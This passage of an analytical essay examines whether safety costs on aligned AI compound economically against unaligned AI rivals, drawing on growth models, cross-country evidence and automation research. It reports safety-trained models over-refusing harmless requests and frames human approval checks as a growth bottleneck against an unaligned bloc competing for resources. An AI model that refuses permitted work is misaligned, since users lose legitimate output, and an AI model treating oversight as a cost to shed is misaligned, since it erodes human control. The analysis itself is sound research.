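Christiano replied that users would not need to choose the investments themselves. A user could ask an AI to gather flexible influence and keep it under the user's control, leaving the methods to the AI. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described AIs given much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow requests to argue that the AI is safe and on broad ones to argue that it can compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were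 only a step in training, and that the AI people finally deployed would learn from a still smarter AI, which would know as much about valuable resources as any unaligned rival.

If Christiano is right about this, users' ignorance need not lower their returns, but their wish to spend still lowers their saving. He also conceded that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The humans would then lose capital up front, and their rival would gain it.

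### Values that are costly to hold

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, that good values could still be at a disadvantage even if engineers had completely solved technical alignment. The usual alignment tax comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI at a chosen goal. Without that difficulty, the content of the goal could still impose a tax. An AI that refuses to lie or steal gives up some profitable strategies. A group that cares about biological humans has to keep them alive and protect them, which its rivals need not do. It may also spend resources making sure its successors share its values, while a rival that does not care what its successors want can use those resources elsewhere.

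Most of these are running costs, so they would compound under constant returns. Some good values, such as wanting to reflect carefully before acting, might instead make a group start later.

Carlsmith's most extreme example is a value system he calls "locust-like", whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent with these values might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. No agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something would do this, including an AI that wanted to turn it into paperclips.

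A group that spreads through space at a fixed speed reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth, so models of saving and capital do not describe this race very well. If locusts and their rivals expand in different directions, a 1% advantage in speed gives the locusts about 3% more space, and that ratio stays the same over time. If both start from the same place and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, the locusts reach every galaxy first.

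In an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so they can gain from an agreement. Carlsmith points out that locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to consume resources as fast as possible. The remaining options are to stop such values from arising or to limit their growth. He finds it frightening how much control this might require, but thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of it.

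The danger may be smaller than the example suggests. Some people Carlsmith has talked to expect all spaceships to reach about the same maximum speed and settled galaxies to be easy to defend, though he is less confident. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and therefore estimated that unrestrained competition with locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter also worried that a race to launch the first probes would disadvantage people who wanted to reflect for longer. If whoever arrives first keeps everything, even a single delay could permanently reduce their share of resources.

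### Penalties that researchers have measured

Researchers measured several alignment costs in 2025 and 2026 by comparing models before and after safety training, or a safeguard with an earlier one. None of them measured an effect on growth.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies. When the replies were short, direct refusals, the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. When the replies included long reasoning before the refusal, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

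The training took 10 minutes on eight H200 chips with the short replies and 15 minutes with the long ones. It therefore used very little computing up front, but the loss of ability would affect everything the model did afterwards. If people used the model for science, that loss would hinder their research.

A better choice of training data can avoid much of this loss. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety examples written by another model disturb a model's own way of reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of safety examples, and its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the set. When the model rewrote the examples in its own words before training, its accuracy fell only to between 42.3% and 48.7%, and its average safety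 scores stayed above 96%.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the training procedure instead. At each step, they calculated one adjustment to make the model safer and another to make it reason better. Where the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety adjustment that would have harmed reasoning. Average scores on general ability tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test.

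This training also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests. On a test set of harmless requests, many of which superficially resembled harmful ones, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, even though Sun and colleagues had included harmless examples in the training to prevent this. Without those examples, the rate was 47.7%. A refused request is lost output, so this too is a running cost, though ordinary users would have harmless requests refused much less often than in this test.

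*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard that screens conversations for attempts to extract dangerous information from a model. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Even if every flagged query had been legitimate and of average value, refusing them would have lowered output by only 0.05%. In the AK example, such a penalty would compound, but after a century the aligned bloc would still have 49.8% of combined capital. The safeguard also uses computing power, but the reported overhead of 3.5% is relative to the previous safeguard rather than to the computing power that Claude uses, so it does not give a value for τ.

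Test scores can also miss what alignment adds. Most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of a similar size, according to Leike. In one comparison, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of it to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. τ was therefore negative when measured by customer preference. However, the unaligned model in that comparison was hard to use because it had not been trained to help users, and an unaligned AI that competently pursued its own goals would be a much stronger competitor.

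The training studies suggest that τ can fall as methods improve, but they used different models and tests, so they do not establish a trend. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that larger models may also lower τ. Researchers often treat concepts inside a model as directions in a space with many dimensions. In Young's theory, safety training reduces ability to the extent that the safety direction overlaps with the directions the model uses for other tasks. Accidental overlap shrinks towards zero as models gain dimensions, but overlap that comes from the structure of the data remains at any size.

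The difference matters most under constant returns. Suppose a running penalty starts at 10% in the AK example and halves every five years. The aligned bloc's capital eventually settles about 10% below its rival's. If the penalty instead never falls below 1%, the bloc keeps growing about 0.15 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival, so the gap keeps widening.

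## Have real economies behaved more like the Solow model or the AK model?

Most ongoing alignment penalties compound only if capital has constant returns, so it would help to know whether capital in real economies has had them. Economists have no data on alignment penalties, but many countries have changed the share of output they invest, and in the models a fall in that share has the same effect as a penalty on saving. A country that permanently raises its investment share should grow faster for a while in the Solow model, and permanently in the AK model.

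### Rich countries after the Second World War

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, began by showing how little American growth has changed. He fitted a constant growth rate to output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended the line to 1987, where it was only about 5% above the actual figure. So anything that permanently affects growth must have stayed roughly constant in the United States, or something else must have cancelled out its changes.

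Jones compared fifteen rich countries between 1950 and 1988. In France, Germany, Britain and the United States, investment in machinery and other equipment rose from under 5% of output to more than 7%. In Japan, total investment rose from 16% of output to 30%. If a unit of capital produces about a quarter of its own value each year, the AK model implies that Japanese growth should have risen by more than three percentage points, but it fell steeply.

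Japan is hard to use as a test because it grew unusually fast while rebuilding after the war, and the slowdown that followed could have hidden a benefit from higher investment. The United States had no such recovery, but its total investment rose only from 16.5% of output to 18.1%, which would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth in the AK model. Jones's confidence interval for the change in American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.9, so an increase of 0.4 could easily go undetected.

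Countries also shifted their investment from buildings to equipment, which wears out sooner, so some of the extra investment only replaced old machines. Jones acknowledged that total investment after depreciation might show no upward trend. In the AK model, faster depreciation can cancel out the effect of a higher saving rate on growth.

Jones also estimated how output responds, year by year, when a country permanently raises investment by one percentage point of output. The table compares his estimate with the two models. The model columns use Mankiw's figures for growth and depreciation and a starting investment rate of 25% of output, the average in Jones's sample.

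| Years | Solow model, capital share one third | AK model | Estimate from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.80% |
| 5 | 0.36% | 1.21% | 0.96% |
| 10 | 0.66% | 2.43% | 1.07% |
| 20 | 1.10% | 4.92% | 1.06% |

After twenty years, the estimated gain almost matches the Solow model's prediction and is far below the AK model's. The timing fits neither model, because three quarters of the gain arrives in the first year, before new factories could have produced much. This is probably because output and investment both rise in a boom. Jones knew of this problem and repeated the calculation with smaller first-year effects, down to zero, and growth still returned to normal within about seven years.

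A more serious weakness is that these estimates rest on Jones's assumption that the effect on growth eventually disappears. He made this assumption because a more general regression had shown no sign of a lasting positive effect. His result is therefore better evidence on how quickly a temporary effect fades than on whether the effect is temporary.

Ellen McGrattan replied in *A Defense of AK Growth Models* (1998) that a few postwar decades were too short a period. Using data from many more countries and going back to the nineteenth century, she found that high investment and high growth roughly go together. She argued that an AK model can accommodate the short-run departures that Jones had found. The longer data help with the problem of postwar recovery, but even a century-long correlation doesn't show whether investment causes growth or growth causes investment.

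### More researchers without faster growth

Jones's evidence on research is stronger. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it grew from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If Paul Romer's model were right, American productivity growth would have risen fivefold. Instead it showed no clear trend, and productivity growth fell in France and Japan.

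Statistical uncertainty weakens the test of investment but hardly matters here, because no plausible error could hide a fivefold increase. Countries use one another's discoveries, so the number of researchers in one country may be the wrong measure. But Jones pointed out that research was expanding in all four countries he examined, so their combined total rose too.

The figures therefore fit Jones's own model better. In that model, a penalty on research lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, at least while people do the research.

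### Why some countries are richer than others

Mankiw, David Romer and Weil (1992) compared countries with each other instead of following them over time. In *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, they asked how much of the difference in income between countries the Solow model can explain. They used each country's average investment share and the growth of its working-age population from 1960 to 1985 to predict its output per working-age person in 1985.

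In a sample of 75 countries, these two numbers explained 59% of the variation in income. But saving had a larger effect than the Solow model predicts. If the capital share is one third, saving 10% more should make a country about 5% richer in the long run, but the estimate was about 13%. For the model to produce an effect that large, the capital share has to be about 0.59. When Mankiw and colleagues held it at one third, the model explained only 28% of the variation.

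They then added skills, measured by the fraction of the working-age population in secondary school. The extended model explained about 80% of the variation. Bernanke and Gürkaynak (2001), in *Is Growth Exogenous?*, repeated the calculation for the full sample of 98 countries and got exponents of 0.31 for physical capital and 0.28 for skills. These add up to a combined capital share of about 0.6. With that share, a 10% productivity penalty eventually lowers output by 23% instead of 14.6%.

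Mankiw gave two other reasons to think capital's share is high. First, saving rates in rich and poor countries differ by a factor of about four. That difference would make rich countries twice as rich as poor ones if the share were one third, and sixteen times as rich if it were two thirds. The actual ratio is more than ten. Second, the return on capital should be high where capital is scarce. If poor countries were poor only because they lacked capital, a share of one third would imply profit rates there of around 1,000% a year, against 10% in rich countries. A share of two thirds would imply about 32%.

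Both arguments assume that every country would produce the same output from the same inputs. If poor countries are less productive, as well as having less capital, they can be very poor without a very high return on capital, just as the return in the aligned bloc recovers after a productivity penalty. The regression by Mankiw and colleagues also assumes that saving is unrelated to whatever else makes a country productive. If honest courts both encourage saving and make firms more efficient, the regression attributes the gain in efficiency to saving and overstates the capital share.

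The good fit doesn't rule out the AK model either. In that model, a country that saves more grows faster, so after some decades it is richer, as in the Solow model. Bernanke and Gürkaynak showed that the same framework suits almost any model that allows steady growth, so telling these models apart requires a further test.

### Countries that invest more also grow faster

In the Solow model, saving has no effect on steady-state growth. Bernanke and Gürkaynak tested this against data from 90 countries between 1960 and 1995, but found that an investment share ten percentage points higher went with growth about 1.4 percentage points a year faster.

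The relationship was less than half as strong among 21 rich countries. It was also weak among 22 countries in the Americas, where the data were consistent with the Solow model. Bernanke and Gürkaynak examined the Americas separately because the region had suffered less wartime destruction and had not recently emerged from colonial rule, so its economies were more likely to be near a steady state. Mankiw may therefore be right that high savers elsewhere grew faster because they were still moving toward a higher level of income.

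To deal with this objection, Bernanke and Gürkaynak looked at productivity growth. In the Solow model, extra saving adds capital but never speeds up productivity growth, even while the economy is adjusting. Yet countries with a saving rate ten percentage points higher tended to have productivity growth about 1.1 percentage points a year faster, and controlling for schooling made little difference.

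This is a difficulty for the Solow model, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. The calculation gives capital a share of 0.35. If capital contributes more than that, perhaps because firms learn from one another's investments, the calculation counts some of its contribution as productivity growth. Saving would then seem to speed up productivity growth even if returns to capital diminish, as long as they diminish slowly.

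The data did not fit the AK model. In that model, *A* is both the ratio of output to capital and the number by which saving is multiplied to give growth, so estimates from the two should match. In the largest sample, the ratio of output to capital puts *A* at about 0.92, while the relationship between saving and growth puts it at 0.40. Growth rose with saving, but by much less than the AK model requires. Bernanke and Gürkaynak also doubted that growth rates could differ forever, because the gaps between countries would then grow without limit. They expected technology to spread eventually from leading countries to the rest.

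In *Capital Accumulation and Growth*, Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli (2004) later found that investment has a lasting effect on growth, using yearly data for 98 countries from 1960 to 1998. They estimated that a country investing 21.6% of its output, a higher share than in three quarters of the countries, grows 0.92 percentage points a year faster in the long run than one investing the median share of 13.5%. When they ran a separate regression for each country, the average effect was slightly smaller and about two thirds of the individual effects were positive. The effect remained when they allowed countries to have permanently different growth rates for other reasons, such as better institutions.

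Bond and colleagues thought that regressions like Jones's were biased. Suppose a good harvest raises output for one year. Growth is high that year and low the next, when output falls back. If a regression uses last year's growth to predict this year's, the reversal makes it understate how long changes in growth last. Bond and colleagues avoided this by using data from at least two years earlier.

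The correction does not fully explain why they disagree with Jones, because even the uncorrected method gave a lasting effect in their sample. The choice of countries probably matters as well. Jones studied only rich countries, where Bernanke and Gürkaynak also found a weaker relationship. A poor country that invests heavily may be importing better technology along with its machines, which a country already using the best technology cannot do.

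### Does saving cause growth, or growth saving?

Firms build factories when they expect to sell more, so high investment could come before high growth even if it had no effect on the long-run growth rate. Bond and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not rule this out. They also cited earlier work by Blomström, Lipsey and Zejan, who found that growth helps predict later investment but investment does not help predict later growth.

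To separate the two directions, Kumar, Mallick and Sen (2026), in *Does productivity growth boost savings?*, searched data on 132 countries from 1961 to 2017 for years in which saving or productivity growth jumped and then stayed high. For saving, the three-year average had to exceed the average of the previous five years by more than five percentage points of output, and remain that much higher in the following years. They found 40 jumps in saving and 26 in productivity growth, and checked that standard economic variables could not have predicted them.

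Saving rose after productivity growth jumped, and was still higher up to ten years later. But jumps in saving, typically of about ten percentage points, were not followed by a lasting rise in productivity growth. In the Philippines, saving rose by more than 20 percentage points of output between 1996 and 2002 with no sustained gain in productivity. In Saudi Arabia, it rose by almost as much between 1998 and 2004, and productivity fell. As a check, Kumar and colleagues dated each jump in productivity growth three years too early, and found no change in saving after the false dates.

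So at least part of the correlation between saving and growth comes from growth raising saving. That weakens the case for the AK model, but the study did not test the model directly, because it measured productivity growth rather than output growth. The result is consistent with the Solow model, in which a jump in saving speeds up output growth for a time but does not change productivity growth.

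In an AK economy, the usual way of calculating productivity would attribute only a third of capital's effect on output to capital and count the rest as productivity. If a unit of capital produced 0.24 units of output, as in the table above, investing an extra 10% of output each year would raise measured annual productivity growth by about 1.6 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues found no sustained rise, which counts against the AK model if the extra saving went into domestic capital. But some of it may have gone into foreign loans or currency reserves, which don't add to domestic capital.

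### How slow adjustment blurs the evidence

Even if the correlation arose entirely because saving raises growth, the effect on growth might not last. The next table shows what happens in each model if a country starts saving a tenth less, again using Mankiw's figures. The middle column gives the average loss of growth over the first 35 years, about the length of the datasets that covered many countries.

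| Capital share | Growth lost per year, first 35 years | Output lost after a century |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.11 points | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 points | 9.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 points | 13.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 points | 25.2% |
| 1 (AK model) | 0.60 points | 45.1% |

For a country that invests the median share of 13.5%, the estimates of Bernanke and Gürkaynak and of Bond and colleagues both imply a loss of about 0.2 points of growth a year. This is a third of the loss the AK model predicts, and almost exactly what a Solow economy with a capital share of one half would lose over 35 years, before its growth recovered.

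How well the Solow model matches the observed differences in growth depends on when saving rates changed. If countries had kept the same saving rates for a century before 1960, Solow economies would have finished adjusting, and saving would no longer cause differences in their growth. Bond and colleagues tried to separate temporary effects from lasting ones, but 38 years of data are weak evidence about what happens after 50 years. If the loss of 0.2 percentage points of annual growth were permanent, output would be about 18% lower after a century, roughly twice the loss in the Solow economy.

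Jones found that growth returned to normal in under ten years, which is faster than even the textbook Solow model predicts, but most cross-country studies find that adjustment takes decades. These estimates cannot both be right about the same economies. The faster one may mostly describe booms and recoveries, and the slower one may partly reflect differences between countries that were omitted from the regressions.

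On balance, the evidence favours diminishing returns to capital, but with a capital share above one third. The simple AK model predicts much larger effects of saving than anyone has found in the data. The textbook Solow model also does not explain well the size of income differences or the link between saving and productivity growth. In real economies, an alignment penalty would probably cause a loss of output that levelled off after several decades, at perhaps one and a half times the loss the textbook Solow model predicts.

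### Economies that need workers

Every country in these studies needed workers for almost everything it produced, and saving more does not add workers. That alone could explain why returns to capital diminished. Full automation would remove the need for workers.

In the extended Solow model, physical capital has an exponent of 0.31 and skills have 0.28, which leaves about 0.4 for basic labour. If machines could do both the basic and the skilled work, capital's exponent would rise to 1. The economy would then behave like the AK model until land or energy became scarce, even though its earlier history would have shown no sign of constant returns to capital.

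Solow's own example, in which the return on machines falls but never below a certain minimum, raises the same problem. While machines are scarce, economists might reasonably estimate a capital share of one third, but they could not tell from data for those years whether the return would ever stop falling.

The positive results are no better a guide. If Bond and colleagues are right that investment permanently raises growth, the reason may be that poor countries learn to use technology that already exists elsewhere, or that workers pick up skills from new equipment. The first effect might stop once every bloc had the best technology, and the second once machines did the work.

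The evidence on research has the same limit, because no country in Jones's data could add researchers by buying chips.

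## Would AI let capital grow without human labour?

If machines could do all the work of making more machines, capital could grow without human labour, and an ongoing efficiency penalty on aligned AI would compound until land or energy became scarce. The tasks that still need people determine how close an AI economy comes to this, and economists disagree about how long those tasks would hold output back.

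### Why more machines add less and less

The *elasticity of substitution* (σ, sigma) measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines, σ is the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines per worker. When σ is below one, production needs both workers and machines, so a shortage of workers eventually limits output. When σ is above one, machines alone can keep output growing.

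The table shows how many times larger output becomes when machines multiply and the workforce stays the same, starting from an economy in which capital earns a third of income.

| Machines | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 | 4.00 |
| 100 times | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| 1,000 times | 1.50 | 10.0 | 126 | 334 |

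If σ is 0.5, no number of machines can raise output by more than half. If σ is 2, as in Solow's 1956 example of growth without technical progress, output eventually rises in proportion to the number of machines. Doubling the machines has a fairly similar effect in every column, so we can't infer much from small changes in capital about what a thousandfold increase would do.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a survey of earlier studies, in which the average estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Trammell and Korinek also take today's elasticity to be no higher than one. An elasticity in this range explains why capital has had diminishing returns so far.

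### Machines that can do every job

If a machine can do anything a worker can, output is simply the sum of what machines and workers produce:

Y = AK + BL

*B* is the output of one worker. Labour's share of income is BL/(AK + BL). Capital can keep growing while the workforce cannot, so this share falls towards zero even if machines never improve. Workers don't necessarily become poorer, because the wage stays at *B*. In the long run, capital grows as in the AK model, and a penalty slows its growth by the same amount.

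Even if machines could do every job, capital would keep growing without human labour only if investment exceeded depreciation, so *sA* must exceed δ. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a unit of capital currently earns 11.5% a year before depreciation of 5%. If *A* were only 0.115, capital could sustain its own growth only if people saved more than 43% of output. At lower saving rates, the economy would settle at a steady state unless machines also became cheaper or more productive.

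*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI and longer lives, treats perfect substitution as a special case of a more general formula and objects that it requires an elasticity far above existing estimates. This is a good reason not to use the perfect-substitution formula for the next few years. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because the estimates come from machines that could do only some jobs and because lasting growth requires only an elasticity above one and enough saving.

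### When robots become worth building

In Hanson's 2001 model, machines able to replace workers cost too much for the wages they would save when they first become possible. Wages then rise as the economy grows, while computers get cheaper. Once the machines earn as much as other investments, firms start to build them instead of relying on the slowly growing human workforce.

Trammell and Korinek give a version in which the cost of a robot never falls. Savers can buy either equipment that people use or robots that do people's jobs. Let *c* be the cost of a robot that does one worker's job. Robots become worth building when

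capital per worker = c × α/(1−α)

With α at one third, firms start investing in robots when each worker has equipment worth half the cost of a robot. If a robot costs $1 million, that is $500,000 of equipment per worker. Equipment earns a better return until that point, after which firms split their investment between the two and an extra robot adds as much output as an extra worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build machines that do all work at a fixed cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make building them profitable.

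If aligned robots do 10% less work for the same price and equipment is unaffected, the threshold for building robots is 11% higher. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year, the aligned bloc starts building robots about five years after its rival. The delay matters little at first, because a robot initially earns no more than equipment did. But once both blocs have switched, the return on the aligned bloc's capital is 7% lower than its rival's, and that loss compounds.

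Hanson also considered jobs that customers want a human to do, perhaps because human service carries status. If such jobs still account for 5% of income after the switch, the economy in his model doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. A 10% productivity penalty would then eventually lower output by 31% instead of 37%, because returns to capital diminish slightly faster.

Machines could take over jobs quickly. In another version of his model, jobs are ranked by how much better people are at them than computers. If this advantage is three times larger three quarters of the way up the ranking than a quarter of the way up, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. That assumes computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year.

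### When machines only make other machines

Capital could have constant returns even if people still did much of the work. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build all the machines, but consumer goods still need workers:

change in K = sAK − δK

C = ((1−s)K)^α L^(1−α)

*C* is the output of consumer goods, and *s* is now the fraction of machines used to build more machines. As in the AK example, capital grows by 10% a year, but with α at one third, consumption grows by only 3.3%. Workers keep two thirds of the income from consumer goods. If aligned AI is 10% less productive at making machines, capital grows by 8.5% and consumption by 2.8%. After a century, people in the aligned bloc consume 39% less than they would have without the penalty. If the two blocs started with equal capital, the aligned one by then has 18% of the total, as in the AK economy.

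Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because a constant labour share requires an elasticity of exactly one in consumer goods. With a lower elasticity, consumption per person would eventually stop growing unless workers became more productive, but the number of machines would still grow. The case matters for a contest over resources because an unaligned AI may have no use for consumer goods. Korinek has suggested that people may always want other people to provide childcare, sport and religious services. These preferences would keep humans employed without slowing an AI that wanted only more machines.

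### Automating one task at a time

Most economists who study automation divide production into tasks. In the model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, people do some tasks and machines do the rest. Every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one.

Capital's share of income then rises as machines take over more tasks, but falls as machines become more plentiful, because the tasks they already do become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of income on them. Agriculture has shrunk as a share of the economy for this reason. Tasks that improve slowly take a growing share of spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

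If machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year, the same workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a workforce growing at *x*/(1−σ) a year. In the long run, capital can grow no faster than *sA* − δ, the rate it would reach if machines did everything.

If *x*/(1−σ) is the lower of these two rates, human tasks remain the bottleneck and output grows at *x*/(1−σ). Workers keep a fixed share of income even as the number of tasks they do shrinks towards zero. In one simulation in the chapter, they still earn about two thirds of income. If *x*/(1−σ) is the higher rate, machines become the bottleneck. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, and the economy becomes an AK economy, in which output is proportional to capital.

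In the AK example, where machines alone could grow by 10% a year, *x* must exceed 5% if σ is 0.5, or 7% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put *x* at about 1.7% a year for American private business since 1950 and 4.2% for the computer industry. By that measure, even the computer industry has automated too slowly to produce an AK economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that a recent model of innovation also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, if automation is fast enough.

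Which alignment penalties compound depends on whether the economy is above or below the threshold. Below it, growth depends on the automation rate *x*, so a bloc that automates tasks 10% more slowly also grows 10% more slowly. With *x* at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, its output would fall about 22% behind over a century. Lower productivity (*A*) or saving (*s*) reduces the level of output but not its growth rate. Above the threshold, growth depends on *A* and *s*, so lower productivity and lower saving compound, while slightly slower automation does not.

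*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how the same race between automation and capital accumulation affects wages. If automation is faster than capital accumulation, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, and wages can fall before every task is automated. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios wages rise at first, then collapse before full automation.

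Their long-run result depends on how complex human work can get. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. If human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Nobody knows which description is right, and past automation provides little evidence because it began with the easier tasks.

### How much the remaining tasks could hold back

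Jones and Tonetti call essential tasks *weak links*, because output depends heavily on whichever tasks are done worst. If tasks that make up a fraction *v* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−v))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5 and *v* is small, output rises by about *v*. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%, or by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines become infinitely productive at half of all human work, worth a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%.

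This is probably too low even if their view of weak links is right, because the formula leaves the released workers idle. If those workers moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%, rising to about 170% once capital had grown in step with output. Output would still be limited, but at a much higher level.

Computers provide some evidence for weak links. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, and computing has become extremely cheap. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen as they got cheaper.

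Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much past growth came from automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had been confined to the tasks they already did in 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

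These figures depend heavily on the chatbot's judgements. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. A lower elasticity matters less. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have eliminated at least 57% of productivity growth.

Jones and Tonetti simulated two future economies in which automation also speeds up research. In one, machines improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The paper is preliminary, and its results have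 already changed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given about a month later, Jones (2026) showed growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the faster economy.

In each economy, they also varied whether machines eventually do the last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth ends up near 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the slower economy, these cases look almost identical for 75 years.

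### A human check as a weak link

An alignment rule could itself create a weak link. Suppose a person must approve some decisions in the aligned bloc, and these approvals make up 3% of tasks. If the unaligned bloc automates everything, it can grow as fast as its machines allow, while the aligned bloc's growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at approving decisions. In the long run, this would reduce the aligned bloc's output far more than a 10% loss of efficiency in every task.

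*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the main limit on growth is the cost of human verification rather than the cost of automation. The aligned bloc could ease this limit by having people check an ever smaller sample of the work, or by using AI it already trusts to check the rest. It would then need to establish that the checking AI is trustworthy, which might also take human time. The unaligned bloc may have a similar problem if its AI systems don't trust one another.

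### How quickly could the last tasks go?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links matter but expect them to disappear sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. But real firms would have strong reasons to work on the tasks that hold output back. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour.

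*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way this could happen. In its model, machines improve at a task as they gather data from doing it. When every task is essential, more capital goes to the tasks with the least data, so machines gradually improve at those too. Automation and capital's share of income both keep rising.

The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at every task that growth requires, mainly because general-purpose robots will arrive by then. Jones and Tonetti list work that seems likely to need people for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten and rewiring an old building. The blog's response is that some such work might resist automation without slowing industrial expansion.

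This reply is stronger for some of those jobs than for others. An economy can build more machines without kindergartens if it no longer needs new workers, but it probably cannot do so without electricians or something that replaces them. Jones and Tonetti's model treats every task as essential to both consumer goods and machines, so it cannot represent a case where industry can expand without people but care work cannot.

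The critics have not estimated a competing model, and Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. But their objection about the data is fair. Jones and Tonetti's figures end between 2017 and 2023, so they reflect almost none of what recent AI systems can do.

### Scenarios to 2030 and progress in robotics

The Anthropic Institute published three scenarios for the American economy by Korinek and colleagues, who describe them as illustrations and give no probabilities. The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, and how far it replaces workers instead of helping them.

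The table gives results for the start of 2030. The last row applies the Solow formula to each scenario's capital share, as if that share stayed the same from then on.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above path without AI | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
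| Capital above path without AI | 0% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Return on capital after depreciation | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Long-run output lost to a 10% productivity penalty | 16.1% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 20.8% |

Even with growth of 15% a year, the extreme scenario is far from constant returns to capital. The growth comes from moving a large amount of office work to machines within a few years, and human labour still earns 45% of income. A 10% penalty would eventually lower output by about a fifth, compared with a sixth without AI.

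The scenarios leave out rapid advances in robotics, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for that reason. A move towards constant returns would therefore most likely appear first in robotics. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software now mainly needs more computing power and data, and that fairly ordinary hardware engineering is the main constraint on robots. Even if that is right, a factory that could build and repair its own robots would need machines to do thousands of different tasks, including those of its suppliers.

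### What a move towards constant returns would look like

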